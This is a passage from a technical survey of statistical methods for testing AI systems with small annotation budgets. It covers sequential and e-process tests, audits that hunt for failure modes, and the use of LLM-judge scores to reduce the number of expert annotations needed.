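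None of the methods helps much when both the gap and the budget are small. With a maximum of 100 trials per program, no test, including the oracle, had more than 50% power in the hardest comparisons. In a real kitchen task, two programs succeeded 68% and 76% of the time in 100 trials each, and no method reached a decision. Snyder and colleagues estimate that a comparison this close would need about 500 trials per program for a good chance of a decision.

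### Grading on a scale instead of pass or fail

A verdict of "failed" gives the same score to a robot that completed most of a task and one that never moved. Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, use scores between 0 and 1 instead, for example the share of subtasks completed. Their test, N-SCORE, is an e-process that pairs up trials of the two programs and multiplies the evidence each time by

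1 + ξ × (new program's score − old program's score),

where ξ is the size of the bet, between 0 and 1, and depends only on earlier trials. With ξ = 0.5 and scores of 0.75 and 0.25, the evidence grows by a quarter. If the new program is no better on average, the multiplier averages at most 1 whatever the distribution of scores, so the usual threshold of 20 applies. (Their theorem describes this as a bound on the probability that the null hypothesis is true after a rejection. Ville's inequality bounds the probability of rejecting a true null hypothesis, which is a different quantity.)

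They reanalysed an existing study of ten tasks. Each program had a maximum of 200 trials on each of the five simulated tasks and 50 on each of the five real-robot tasks. The graded scores had six to eight levels. The totals below cover both programs and count the full budget for tasks without a decision.

| Method | Scoring | Trials in simulation (of 2,000) | Trials on real robots (of 500) |
|---|---|---|---|
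| STEP | pass/fail | 1,280 | 376 |
| E-process for pass/fail data | pass/fail | 1,486 | 398 |
| N-SCORE | graded | 598 | 286 |
| An older e-process for bounded scores | graded | 604 | 260 |

Switching from pass/fail to graded scores saved far more trials than changing the test. On one of the real tasks, cutting an apple, both graded methods reached a decision after 29 trials, while no pass/fail method reached one within 50. The older e-process for bounded scores did about as well as N-SCORE, which suggests that the benefit comes mostly from the extra information in each trial.

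But the graded test compares average progress, and one program can make more progress on average even if neither completes the task more often. An evaluator who has promised a failure rate below a limit still has to count failures. For choosing between two prompts or two versions of a system, graded scores are an easy way to get more information from 50 cases, provided annotators can assign them consistently.

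The e-process's disadvantage in power disappears with enough trials, even on pass/fail data. In simulations with a maximum of 1,000 trials, its power on the hardest comparisons was 96%, compared with 95% for STEP. Across all the comparisons, it took 118 trials on average and STEP took 95.

### Sequential stopping on large benchmarks

*Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues, 2026) applies Pocock's method to benchmarks for models that process both images and text. The paper reanalyses the results of 206 models on 31 datasets, starting with 600 examples and adding 100 at a time. The evaluator can stop when the confidence interval is narrow enough, when one model is significantly better, when a difference is too small to matter, or when further examples add little precision.

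Stopping once the interval narrowed to ±2.5 points saved 80% of the examples, and accepting ±3 points saved about 85%. A rule based on diminishing returns saved 44% and widened the interval by only 0.13 points compared with running every example. The savings are large because the benchmark has many more examples than most decisions require. For a model that is right half the time, an ordinary 95% interval of ±2.5 points takes about 1,500 pass/fail cases, and 50 cases give an interval of about ±14 points. An LLM judge scored the outputs, so the method mostly saved computing time, not annotators' time.

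Reliability depends on assumptions that a benchmark of this size meets more easily than a small evaluation does. The cutoffs assume that averages are approximately normal and that the number of looks is fixed beforehand. Arviv and colleagues also don't correct for comparing many models at once, so their error rates apply to one comparison at a time. A user can claim a significant difference only at one of the planned looks. Arviv and colleagues say that a user may stop for any reason and keep the guarantee, but at any other point this is true only if the user makes no such claim.

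### Choosing between the three designs

The fixed-sample test remains the right choice when all the verdicts arrive in one batch. If they arrive gradually and the budget has a firm ceiling, a capped sequential test is usually better than a fixed-sample test or an uncapped sequential one. For 50 cases and a 10% limit, five planned looks cause no loss of power. The evaluator should set the cap at the number of cases they would actually pay for, because a higher cap makes the early looks too strict. They also have to fix the limit, and either the looks or the stopping threshold, before the first verdict.

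An e-process is worth using, despite its lower power, if nobody can set a maximum number of cases in advance. It also suits an evaluator who expects a very large gap, since it then stops about as soon as a capped test with a well-chosen cap, and the evaluator doesn't have to choose one. An evaluator who starts with a capped test and then gets more money should redesign the test while the conditional probability is still above zero. Once the test reaches its cap without a rejection, the only valid option is to start again with new cases and a new error budget, and to report both attempts.

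## What can be tested when the tester also chooses the cases

The tests so far let the evaluator decide when to stop, but every case was drawn at random from one population, such as all the hospital's notes. Evaluators who want to improve a system rarely choose cases at random. Once they see a failure, they look for more like it, because each one gives the developer something to fix.

Deliberately looking for failures finds them much faster than random sampling. *Evaluating More with Less* (2026) compares ways of choosing a fifth of a benchmark's tasks for testing AI agents. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks, choosing 100 that an LLM judge rated as difficult exposed a median of 53 failures, compared with 27.4 for random choice. But the paper reports that choosing by difficulty does not work for estimating the success rate on the whole benchmark. An evaluator who counted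 failures among the 100 difficult tasks would put the failure rate at about 53%, roughly twice the estimate from a random 100.

### Why hunting hides the average failure rate

One extraction system at the hospital might fail on 32% of cases in each of the 28 categories, while another fails on 32% of cases in the patient contacts category only, giving it an overall failure rate of 1.1%. An evaluator who annotates 50 cases, all from patient contacts, would expect about 16 failures from either system. The number of failures has the same distribution for both, so no calculation can tell them apart. Statisticians call the overall rate *unidentifiable* from such data.

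The overall rate becomes identifiable again if the evaluator knows how likely each case was to be selected and every case had some chance. The evaluator can then give less weight to over-sampled cases. For example, if half the sample comes from patient contacts, which is one category in 28, each of those cases gets a weight of 1/14. This correction doesn't work for cases picked on a hunch, because their selection probabilities are unknown.

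Kaur makes a similar argument about benchmarks of harmful requests, where someone chose the prompts but did not search for failures case by case. If all of a model's harmful outputs come from a kind of request that is almost absent from the test set but very common in deployment, the model can pass the test with no harmful outputs and still produce them most of the time in deployment. She concludes that a clean result puts no upper limit on the deployment failure rate without an assumption linking test requests to deployment requests.

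### The model's null hypothesis and the auditor's

Zhou and colleagues therefore test for failure modes instead of the average. They call the person or program that chooses the cases the *auditor*. The auditor's *strategy* is any rule, even an improvised one, for choosing which group to sample from next based on the annotations so far.

The evaluator sets the accuracy threshold q, with p0 = 1 − q as before, and epsilon, the smallest share of the population that a group must have to count (5% in the hospital audit). Zhou and colleagues then define two null hypotheses:

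- The *model's null hypothesis* is that every group with a share of at least epsilon has an accuracy of at least q. Rejecting it means that a failure mode exists.
- The *auditor's null hypothesis* is that, from some case no later than case m onwards, every group the strategy selects has an accuracy below q. In other words, the search settles on failing groups within a budget of m cases. Rejecting it means that the system has passed this particular audit.

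The budget m is only a deadline for the search. Without one, the auditor could always claim that the next case would start a failing streak. The auditor can continue the audit after case m for as long as they like and keep changing the strategy.

The model's null hypothesis is stricter than it looks, because the definition allows any group, including one made up of only the inputs the system gets wrong. If a system always gives the same answer to the same input, an evaluator could in principle put all its failures into one group and add inputs it gets right until the group is 5% of the population. With q = 0.85, that group is a failure mode if failures make up more than 15% of it, which is 0.75% of the population. A system with 99% accuracy would therefore violate the hypothesis. In practice the evaluator probably means groups that someone could describe without knowing the answers, such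 as the note categories, and should say so before starting.

Once the auditor has picked a group, the case must be drawn from it at random. If the auditor picks a group with a 10% failure rate and then selects its most suspicious-looking case, that case may have a 40% chance of failing. The guarantee then holds only if cases as suspicious as that one make up at least 5% of the population. Drawing at random is also difficult when no pool of inputs exists yet and the auditor has to write the cases or have an LLM generate them. Zhou and colleagues say it is then more honest to describe the audit as a test on the inputs this procedure generates, which only approximate the real ones.

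### Four ways to bet that a failure mode exists

All four statistics for the model's null hypothesis are e-processes, so the auditor can reject the hypothesis as soon as the chosen statistic passes 20, provided they chose it in advance.

The *likelihood ratio* is the fixed bet from earlier sections. The auditor chooses a gap delta and bets that the failure rate is p1 = p0 + delta. With q = 0.85 and delta = 0.25, this is the earlier bet on 40% against a limit of 15%. Its multiplier averages at most 1 if the failure rate is within the limit. If the model's null hypothesis is true, every group the auditor may select is within the limit, so the average stays at or below 1 however the auditor chooses. Hunting is therefore legitimate here, but not in a test of the overall rate.

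The groups can also change from case to case, and the evidence accumulates across all of them. However, a rejection shows only that some group fails too often. An auditor who rejects after annotating ten cases of patient contacts and ten about mental health has not shown which group fails too often, or how badly.

The *adaptive alternative* uses universal inference to replace the fixed p1 with an estimate from earlier cases. In their experiments, Zhou and colleagues start from a grid of possible accuracies below q, give more weight to those that have predicted the results better so far, and use the weighted average as the next bet. A parameter controls how quickly the weights change. When it is 1, the method is the same as the averaging method described earlier, applied to the grid.

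Both of these bets start at case 1, which is a problem for an auditor who needs time to find the failing group. Every clean case during the search reduces the evidence, and later failures have to make up the loss. The two *Shiryaev-Roberts* versions, one for the fixed bet and one for the adaptive one, divide the money among possible starting points instead:

evidence after case t = w1 × (bet started at case 1) + w2 × (bet started at case 2) + … + wt × (bet started at case t).

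The auditor sets the weights w1, w2 and so on in advance, and they add up to 1. The share for case 11 is not bet until case 11, so the earlier clean cases don't change it.

The name comes from work in the 1960s on detecting when a process changes, such as a machine going out of adjustment. The original statistic has no weights, which amounts to adding a new unit of money at every case. Its average under the null hypothesis can be as high as t after t cases, so it is not an e-value. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*, develop such sums for monitoring and limit how often false alarms occur. If the alarm is raised when the sum reaches 20, the first false alarm comes after at least 20 cases on average. That is acceptable for a machine that an engineer can check and restart, but it is a far weaker guarantee than a 5% limit on the chance of ever raising a false alarm. The weights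 restore the 5% limit.

### What spreading the money costs

The weights reduce the evidence because only part of the money is on the right starting point. If the auditor spreads it evenly over the first 50 cases, each share is 1/50, and a single share would have to grow 1,000-fold to bring the total to 20. The logarithm of the evidence then has to grow by ln 50 = 3.9 more than the usual ln 20 = 3.0. At the average growth of 0.183 per case for a 40% failure rate, that would take 21 more cases. The actual number is smaller, because the shares that start shortly before or after the right moment also grow.

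The table gives the case at which the evidence reaches 20 when q = 0.85 and the bet is on a 40% failure rate. For simplicity, the search produces only clean cases until it finds a group with a 40% failure rate, and from then on the first and third of every five cases fail. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) uses the same front-loaded weights for a related problem. They put 49% of the money on case 1, 13% on case 2 and 0.7% on case 10, and always leave some for later cases.

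| Clean cases before the search finds the group | Bet started at case 1 | Spread evenly over 50 starting points | Front-loaded weights | Bet started at exactly the right case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13 | 26 | 16 | 13 |
| 10 | 41 | 33 | 38 | 23 |
| 20 | 71 | 43 | 56 | 33 |

If the auditor knows where to look, spreading the money evenly doubles the number of cases needed. If the search takes 20 cases, spreading it saves 28 cases. Front-loaded weights lose little when the auditor is right immediately, and they still beat betting everything from case 1 after a slow start. With a budget of 50 cases, a bet from case 1 can still succeed after a search of about ten clean cases but not after 20, so an auditor without a strong suspicion should spread the money.

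The formula of Zhou and colleagues doesn't count the money set aside for a future starting point until its case arrives, so the evidence begins below 1. Li and colleagues add this unspent money to the total, which is also valid and never lowers the evidence. The addition is always less than one unit and wouldn't change any number in the table.

### Betting that the audit has been passed

The auditor bets against the null hypothesis by betting on a failure rate below the limit. This rate is either fixed or estimated from earlier cases. The bet starts at case m, and cases before m do not count.

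Zhou and colleagues prove that no valid test can avoid this wait. Suppose that m = 40 and the auditor has 39 clean cases, all from easy categories. The auditor's strategy could be to continue with easy categories, which makes the null hypothesis false, or to switch to the failing categories at case 40 and stay there, which makes it true. The first 39 cases are the same under both strategies, so a test that rejects with a probability above 5% under the first would also do so under the second, where rejecting is an error. Any valid test therefore has at most a 5% chance of rejecting before case m, even when the null hypothesis is false.

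The whole procedure is short:

1. Before the first case, fix q, epsilon, m and the bets, and set both measures of evidence to 1.
2. Pick a group with a share of at least epsilon, using the annotations so far.
3. Draw a random case from that group, run the system on it and annotate the output.
4. Update the evidence against the model's null hypothesis. If it is above 20, stop and report that a failure mode exists.
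5. If this is case m or later, update the evidence against the auditor's null hypothesis. If it is above 20, stop and report that the system passed the audit.
6. Otherwise return to step 2. If the money runs out, report that the audit was inconclusive.

Running two tests at once would normally double the chance of a false conclusion, and the usual remedy, the Bonferroni correction, would raise each test's threshold to 40. Zhou and colleagues prove that the procedure doesn't need this correction, because the two null hypotheses can't both be true. If every group meets the performance threshold, there are no failing groups for a strategy to settle on.

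| Situation | Model's null hypothesis | Auditor's null hypothesis | False conclusion that the 5% limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| No failure mode exists | true | false | "a failure mode exists" |
| A failure mode exists, and the search settles on failing groups by case m | false | true | "the system passed" |
| A failure mode exists, but the search doesn't settle on failing groups by case m | false | false | none |

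The guarantee is weakest in the last row, where the search misses the failure mode. Both hypotheses are then false, so rejecting either one is formally correct. A pass doesn't count as an error, even though the system has a failure mode. The 5% limit on false passes therefore applies only when the search finds the failure mode.

### When the two hypotheses are opposites

The last row no longer applies if the search always succeeds. Zhou and colleagues call a strategy *asymptotically consistent* if, whenever a failure mode exists, the accuracy of the groups it selects converges to a value below q. They prove that, with such a strategy, the two null hypotheses become exact opposites as m grows without limit, so passing the audit then means that no failure mode exists.

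A strategy that settles on failing groups has found a failure mode, and this direction of the proof needs no assumption. The converse, that a consistent strategy eventually settles on failing groups if a failure mode exists, is the definition of consistency. The hard part is therefore determining whether a given strategy is consistent.

Zhou and colleagues' simplest example of a consistent strategy is to annotate random cases, train a model to predict which inputs fail, and use its predictions to pick the groups. They prefer bandit algorithms, which choose repeatedly among options with unknown payoffs, here the chance of finding a failure. They say that the known limits on how much such algorithms lose to poor choices imply consistency, but this is not quite true by their own definition. Those limits make poor choices rare, but the standard algorithms return to every option from time to time,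 so they never settle permanently. Formally, the auditor's null hypothesis is then false even when the algorithm has found the failure mode and draws 95% of its cases from it. An auditor who wants the theorem to apply has to end the exploration at some point.

### The smallest number of cases for a pass

A clean case can multiply the evidence against the auditor's null hypothesis by at most 1/q, which happens when the whole bet is on clean cases. At q = 0.85 this factor is 1.176, so the evidence is at most 18.6 after 18 clean cases and 21.9 after 19. A pass therefore needs at least 19 clean cases. Case m is the first of them, so the earliest possible pass is at case m + 18.

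| Threshold q | Clean cases needed | Earliest pass if m = 10 | Earliest pass if m = 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 14 | case 23 | case 53 |
| 0.85 | 19 | case 28 | case 58 |
| 0.90 | 29 | case 38 | case 68 |
| 0.95 | 59 | case 68 | case 98 |

With m = 40, the setting Zhou and colleagues use in their main experiments, an evaluator with 50 cases can't pass any system at these thresholds. At q = 0.85, the evidence at case 50 is at most 6.0. A pass within 50 cases is possible only if m is at most 32. An audit can end in failure much sooner, because with the bet on 40%, the evaluator can report a failure mode at case 4 if the first four cases all fail.

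The figure of 19 also assumes the riskiest bet, which drops to zero at the first failure. If the groups that the auditor selects have a 5% failure rate, well within the limit, the probability of 19 clean cases is only 38%. A bet on a 5% failure rate needs 27 clean cases, or 38 cases in total if one fails. With m = 10 and a budget of 50, this bet leads to a pass 45% of the time if the selected groups have a 5% failure rate, and 84% of the time if they have a 2% failure rate.

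The auditor also has to fix m before starting. Someone who looked back after 50 cases and chose m to match the start of a clean streak would be picking the best of many bets. Zhou and colleagues recommend a higher m when failures would be costly or the failure mode might be rare. To make sure that a typical user won't run into a failure mode, they suggest setting m to roughly the number of tries such a user would make.

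### What a pass means

A pass means that at least once from case m onwards, the strategy selected a group with an accuracy of at least q. The chance of concluding this falsely is at most 5%. Other selected groups may have been less accurate, and the result doesn't apply to groups that the strategy never selected.

A pass can establish very little if the auditor doesn't hunt for failures. Suppose an auditor tests the hospital's system at q = 0.83 by drawing cases at random from all the notes. The selected group is then the whole population, whose accuracy is 88%, so the auditor's null hypothesis is false and a pass is correct, even though accuracy is below 0.83 in 11 of the 28 categories. With the best fixed bet, passing would take about 310 cases, counting from case m.

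Zhou and colleagues warn against claiming that a system is robust when the auditor is weak, and they link this warning to an existing criticism that poorly designed red-teaming can be "security theater". In their experiments, audits with a sampling plan fixed in advance often passed systems that had a failure mode. They call those passes mathematically correct but easy to misread. They address strong auditors with the theorem on consistency, and they recommend combining expert knowledge, which helps when data are scarce, with a learning algorithm, which can provide the consistency.

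That answer is sound for very large m, but it doesn't help much at 10 to 50 cases, because consistency only describes what the search eventually finds. If a failure mode covers 5% of the population and has a 40% failure rate, each random case has a 2% chance of revealing a failure in that group. An auditor who begins with random cases has an 83% chance of seeing no such failure after nine cases and a 45% chance after 39. A consistent learning algorithm could therefore reach case m without any of these failures to learn from. An expert who suspects the right group from the beginning does far better, but no theorem guarantees that the expert's suspicion is right.

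With a small budget, passes are also more likely to come from weak searches. Suppose a system has no failure mode at q = 0.85, with a 4% failure rate overall and 10% in its worst large group. With the best fixed bet, an auditor who samples at random needs an average of about 47 cases after case m to pass it. A strong auditor, who concentrates on the worst group, needs about 275, because a 10% rate is hard to distinguish from the limit of 15%. Zhou and colleagues consider the larger number desirable because it reflects a more searching audit. But it also means that a pass within 50 cases comes either from a system that does very well even in its worst groups or from an auditor who wasn't looking at them.

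The evaluator can find out which of these is more plausible by testing the audit itself. Kaur asks red teams to measure how often their procedure detects a problem in a *positive control*, a model known to have it. She notes that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report the detection rate. In an audit for failure modes, the evaluator could deliberately damage the system's performance on one group and repeat the audit several times. The value of a pass can then be calculated from the odds, as for an expert's attack campaign. Suppose the audit finds the damage only 30% of the time, wrongly reports a failure mode in 5% of sound systems, and always ends in either a pass or a fail. A pass then multiplies the odds that a system is sound by 0.95/0.70, or about 1.4, which is very weak evidence.

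Li and colleagues compute an upper bound on the probability that the next task will produce a kind of failure that testing has not yet revealed. The bound is valid at any stopping time, so the developer stops testing and the system passes when the bound is low enough. Because the tasks are drawn at random from the system's expected use, or from another distribution with a known correction, the result applies to users and doesn't depend on how well an auditor searches for failures.

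The probability of finding a new kind of failure falls as testing reveals more kinds, because a kind the developer has seen no longer counts. A system that often fails in three familiar ways can therefore pass, on the assumption that the developer has fixed those failures or planned for them. The evaluator also needs a consistent rule for deciding whether a failure is new. The bound also requires many cases for a small evaluation. If all failures were of different kinds, the first failure would always be new, so a run with no failures needs at least 59 cases to bring a valid 95% bound down to 5%, the same as in a fixed-sample test of the overall failure rate.

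## How automatic scores can replace some human annotations

An LLM judge can score thousands of outputs for less than an expert charges for a few dozen, but nobody knows in advance how often its scores will differ from the expert's. In *prediction-powered inference*, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, the judge scores every case, the expert annotates a few, and the differences on those few are used to correct the judge's average.

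### Correcting the judge's average

Write each score and each annotation as 1 for a failure and 0 for a pass. The formula is

corrected failure rate = average score over all cases + average of (annotation − score) over the annotated cases.

Suppose the judge scores 2,000 outputs and marks 9% of them as failures. An expert annotates 50 of these outputs, drawn at random, and finds three failures that the judge missed and one false alarm. The average correction is (3 − 1)/50, or 4 percentage points, so the estimated failure rate is 13%. This estimate is right on average however bad the judge is, because the expected correction offsets the judge's average error.

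The estimate's precision depends on the judge's quality. At the hospital's failure rate of 12%, a single annotation has variance 0.12 × 0.88 = 0.106. If the judge's misses and false alarms are equally common, the difference between annotation and score has a variance equal to their disagreement rate. When the pool of scored cases is very large, the number of annotations needed is therefore multiplied by that rate divided by 0.106. The table shows how many annotations then give the same precision as 50 without a judge.

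| Judge and expert disagree on | Squared correlation of scores and annotations | Annotations needed, full correction | Annotations needed, best weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% of cases | 0.82 | 9 | 9 |
| 5% | 0.58 | 24 | 21 |
| 10% | 0.28 | 47 | 36 |
| 20% | 0.00 | 95 | 50 |

An automatic judge that agrees with the expert 90% of the time saves only three annotations out of 50. A judge that passed every case would agree 88% of the time and save none. At 80% agreement, correcting the judge's scores nearly doubles the number of annotations needed.

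The usual remedy, shown in the last column, is to multiply the scores by a weight between 0 and 1 in both parts of the formula. With the best weight, the share of annotations saved equals the squared correlation. If the judge is useless, the best weight is 0 and the estimate uses only the annotations.

The top row is too optimistic for a real evaluation. If the judge and the expert disagree on 2% of cases, a sample of nine annotated cases will contain no disagreement 83% of the time. The usual error bar for the correction is then zero, for the same reason that the Wald interval has zero width after a run of clean cases.

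### Why a clean claim still takes 59 annotations

Suppose the judge passes all 10,000 outputs in a pool, and the evaluator wants to claim a failure rate below 5%. A system that fails 5% of the time in ways the judge can't detect would get the same scores. If those failures are scattered at random, the probability that n annotated cases are all clean is 0.95^n, however the evaluator chooses them. So the claim takes 59 clean annotations, the same number as without a judge.

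The evaluator can do better only by knowing something about the judge beforehand. If the judge is known to catch at least half of the failures, a 5% failure rate would have produced about 250 flagged outputs, so seeing none is very strong evidence against a rate that high. But measuring how many failures a judge catches takes annotated failures, which is why Yan wants 50 to 100 of them.

Automatic scores help more with estimating a moderate failure rate, where each annotation corrects an already reasonable guess.

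### Selecting cases with known probabilities

The evaluator can also use the scores to choose which cases the expert annotates, as long as the evaluator knows each case's chance of selection. Suppose the judge flags 100 of 1,000 cases. The expert annotates 25 random flagged cases, of which 20 fail, and 25 random unflagged ones, of which one fails. Each annotated flagged case represents four cases and each unflagged one represents 36, so the estimated failure rate is (20 × 4 + 1 × 36)/1,000, or 11.6%. The raw rate among the annotated cases, 21 in 50 or 42%, is too high because flagged cases are overrepresented.

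Weighting each case by one divided by its selection probability is called *inverse-probability weighting*. The standard error here is about 3.6 points, compared with 4.5 for 50 cases drawn from the whole pool. Annotating nine flagged and 41 unflagged cases would reduce it to about 3.1, because most of the uncertainty is about failures the judge missed. An evaluator who wants to estimate the overall rate, rather than find failures, should therefore annotate mostly unflagged cases.

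The evaluator has to give every case a selection probability above zero before each draw, then let a random number generator make the draw. An expert can raise a case's probability on a hunch but can't pick the case directly.

### CELEUS step by step

*CELEUS* (2026) combines scores, weighted selection and e-processes, so that the evaluator can stop at any time. It starts from a fixed pool of N cases, and each round adds one annotation:

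1. Before the first round, a small *surrogate* model supplies a score for every case. These scores don't change.
2. The evaluator gives every unannotated case a selection probability q. Cases whose scores are more uncertain get a higher q, but no case gets less than 0.4 times an equal share.
3. The evaluator draws one case with these probabilities and obtains its annotation.
4. The evaluator estimates the pool's failure rate as (earlier annotations + scores of all other cases) / N + (new annotation − its score) / (N × q).
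5. For every candidate failure rate, an e-process bets half its money that the estimates will be above the candidate and half that they will be below. The candidate is ruled out when the evidence against it reaches 40.
6. The evaluator widens the remaining interval to cover the population as well as the pool, and stops once it is narrow enough.

The threshold is 40 instead of 20 because the pool interval uses half of the 5% error and the last step uses the other half.

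An evaluator has a pool of 1,000 cases with an average score of 8%. In the first round, the evaluator draws a case with a score of 0.3 and a selection probability of 0.004, four times its probability under uniform sampling. If the case fails, the estimate is 0.08 + 0.7/4, or 25.5%. If it passes, the estimate is 0.08 − 0.3/4, or 0.5%. Single estimates vary widely, but their average over all possible draws is exactly the pool's failure rate, which is the only property the e-process requires.

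The ideal q is proportional to the size of the score's error. That error is unknown until the case is annotated, so the method uses uncertainty instead.

Uneven selection can also increase the number of annotations needed. If every score is 0 and a case fails after being selected with 0.4 times the probability it would have under equal selection, it counts as 2.5 failures. Each bet has to be small enough to allow for such a failure. With this kind of bet and a threshold of 20, ruling out a 5% failure rate can take 149 annotations with no failures instead of 59.

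The experiments in *CELEUS* used three benchmarks with existing labels and revealed a label only when the method selected its case. The table gives the median number of annotations needed to narrow the 95% interval to a width of 5 points, or about ±2.5.

| Benchmark | Cases in the pool | Standard e-process, random cases | CELEUS without scores, random cases | Full CELEUS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (sentiment) | 68,221 | 6,889 | 3,844 | 3,156 |
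| MMLU (exam questions) | 115,700 | 8,144 | 5,110 | 3,242 |
| AG News (topics) | 127,600 | 15,336 | 8,298 | 5,840 |

The method in the last column saves 54% to 62% compared with the standard e-process. Much of this saving comes from building the interval differently, since the version without scores already saves 37% to 46%. Scores and guided selection together save 18% to 37% of what remains.

These counts are about a hundred times larger than a suite of 10 to 50 cases, and well above the roughly 1,500 random cases required for an ordinary interval of ±2.5 points. The extra annotations are needed for an interval that is valid every time the results are checked and doesn't rely on a normal approximation.

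Valid intervals still matter when cases are selected adaptively. In a synthetic test, *CELEUS* compared its intervals with those of Cer-Eval, an earlier method that regroups the cases as results arrive. When each method stopped, Cer-Eval's 95% interval missed the true rate 16.1% of the time, and the CELEUS interval missed it 2.1%.

### From the pool to the population

The pool is itself a sample. Even an evaluator who annotated all of it would know only the pool's failure rate, and the rate in the population could differ. The correction in the last step, which comes from Hoeffding's inequality, adds

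√(ln(2/a) / (2N))

to each side of the interval, where a is the share of the error spent on this step. With a = 0.025, it gives:

| Cases in the pool (N) | Added to each side |
|---|---|
| 50 | 20.9 points |
| 100 | 14.8 points |
| 500 | 6.6 points |
| 1,000 | 4.7 points |
| 68,221 | 0.6 points |

This number depends only on the size of the pool, so more annotations don't reduce it. With fewer than about 3,500 cases in the pool, it makes the interval wider than 5 points even if the expert annotates every case, unless the failure rate is so close to 0% or 100% that part of the interval would fall outside that range and is cut off.

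An evaluator with only 50 cases should therefore not use this method to make claims about the population. If all 50 are clean, the method's interval for the failure rate extends to at least 21%, while the exact two-sided interval from the same annotations ends at 7.1%. Hoeffding's inequality is loose here because it must hold for every failure rate, including 50%, where samples vary most. The exact interval also requires no separate step for the population, because 50 cases drawn at random are already a sample of it.

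A judge can't help this evaluator either, because the expert annotates every case and leaves none for the judge to score. If the claim concerns only those 50 cases, 22 clean annotations drawn at random are enough to show that fewer than five fail. Showing that the failure rate in the population is below the same 10% limit takes 29 clean annotations.

The hospital's better option is to collect more inputs, because notes are plentiful and running the extraction system and a judge on several thousand of them costs little compared with the expert's time.

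### How few annotations a perfect judge could save

Csillag, Struchiner and Goedert (2025), in *Prediction-Powered E-Values*, correct the e-process itself instead of the average. Cases arrive one by one, and a random draw sends each to the expert with probability π. If the expert doesn't see the case, its score determines the multiplier. If the expert does, the multiplier is

[multiplier for the annotation − (1 − π) × multiplier for the score] / π.

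Averaged over the random draw, this multiplier equals the one the annotation alone would have given. The result is therefore an e-process however good or bad the scores are, and the evaluator can stop at any time. The evaluator can also improve the scoring model and change π, as long as both changes use only past data.

But π can't be arbitrarily small. For example, in a test of a 10% limit that bets on a 30% failure rate, a failure multiplies the evidence by 3 and a clean case by 0.78. If π were 50% and the expert passed a case that the judge had failed, the formula would give (0.78 − 1.5)/0.5, which is negative. To prevent this, π must be at least 1 − 0.78/3, or 74%. An evaluator who wants the expert to see only 10% of cases has to shrink the bet until a failure multiplies the evidence by 1.10 and a clean case by 0.99.

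The table works out the consequences for a judge that is always right, ignoring the overshoot past 20.

| Claim | True failure rate | Annotations if the expert sees every case | Cases scored if the expert sees 10% | Annotations if the expert sees 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failure rate above 10% | 30% | 20 | 146 | 15 |
| Failure rate below 5% | 1% | 121 | 757 | 76 |

Reducing π to 1% barely changes the last column. Even a perfect judge saves only about a quarter of the annotations in the first row, because most of them are needed in case the judge is wrong. In the second row it saves more than a third, but the total is still above 50.

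Csillag and colleagues tested the method on long streams of data. They report what share of cases was annotated, from 0.5% to 10%, but not how many. In one test, they estimated how common diabetes is from survey answers, with 1% of the diagnoses revealed. Their interval was narrower than one based on the revealed diagnoses alone. Filling in the missing diagnoses with uncorrected predictions gave an even narrower interval, but it did not contain the true rate.

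### Letting the data choose the weight

The best weight for the scores depends on how accurate the judge is, which the evaluator learns only from the annotations. Park, Zecchin and Simeone (2025), in *Adaptive Prediction-Powered AutoEval with Reliability and Efficiency Guarantees*, divide the starting money among ten e-processes, each with a different weight between 0 and 1. As in the averaging method, the e-processes that grow most come to make up most of the total. In a simulation of a system with a 10% failure rate, the favoured weight was about 0.9 for a judge that was right 99% of the time, about 0.5 for one that was right 90% of the time, and 0 for one that was right 70% of the time.

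The algorithm rejects if the total reaches the threshold at any point up to the planned number of annotations. Dividing the money among ten weights can reduce the evidence by up to a factor of ten, so the best weight may have to reach 200 to bring the total to 20. This loss is minor in a long evaluation but can be large with 30 cases. Park and colleagues prove that their method needs no more annotations than using no scores or using them at full weight, but they acknowledge that the proof holds only in the limit of very strict error levels.

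Their experiments used 100 to 300 human-labelled cases and allowed a 10% error. In one, they looked for the most compressed version of a language model that lost at most 10% in performance. The method found smaller models than testing on human labels alone when the judge was good, and did about as well when the judge was poor.

### Using the results of earlier models

An organisation that has already tested many models on the same questions can use those results to predict which questions a new model will get right. In *Efficient Evaluation of LLM Performance with Statistical Guarantees*, Wu, Nair and Candès (2026) fit a statistical model that describes each earlier model by a few abilities and each question by the abilities it requires. Their method, Factorized Active Querying (FAQ), then favours questions whose outcomes are hard to predict and those that reveal the most about the new model's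 abilities. It corrects the predictions with inverse-probability weights, as CELEUS does.

FAQ matched the precision of random selection with up to five times fewer questions, so its "effective sample size" was up to five times larger. The evaluator has to fix the number of questions in advance, and the stated coverage holds only approximately, for large samples. Wu and colleagues calculate that a simple interval without this approximation would extend 157 points on each side of the estimate at 1,200 labels, which is too wide to be useful.

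*Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Hsu and Shekhar, 2026) develops a version that allows stopping at any time and compares two kinds of e-process. One uses likelihood ratios and is the fastest possible if the predictions are exactly right, but it loses evidence when the new model differs from the earlier ones. The other bets on the corrected estimate and handles bad predictions better, but it performs worse when some questions have a very small chance of selection, as in the 149-case example.

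In simulations with 500 questions and five kinds of new model, no rule for selecting questions was best in every setting, and picking them at random was often competitive. When the bet was based on the corrected estimate, random selection performed reasonably well in all five settings. The simulations stopped once the interval was between 5 and 15 points wide, so the results apply to estimation, not to pass/fail decisions on a handful of cases.

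Neither approach suits a team with 50 cases and one or two earlier versions of its system, because that is probably too little history to learn from. The table compares the five methods.

| Method | What it needs besides annotations | When it is valid | Annotations in its tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| CELEUS | a large pool with scores | any stopping time | 3,156 to 5,840 |
| Prediction-powered e-values | a stream of scored cases | any stopping time | 0.5% to 10% of the stream |
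| Adaptive AutoEval | a judge and unannotated cases | any time up to a planned maximum | 100 to 300 |
| FAQ | earlier models' results on the same questions | fixed budget, large samples | 1,200 in a worked example |
| Hsu and Shekhar's method | earlier models' results on the same questions | any stopping time | up to 500, simulated |

### When the annotated subset is too small

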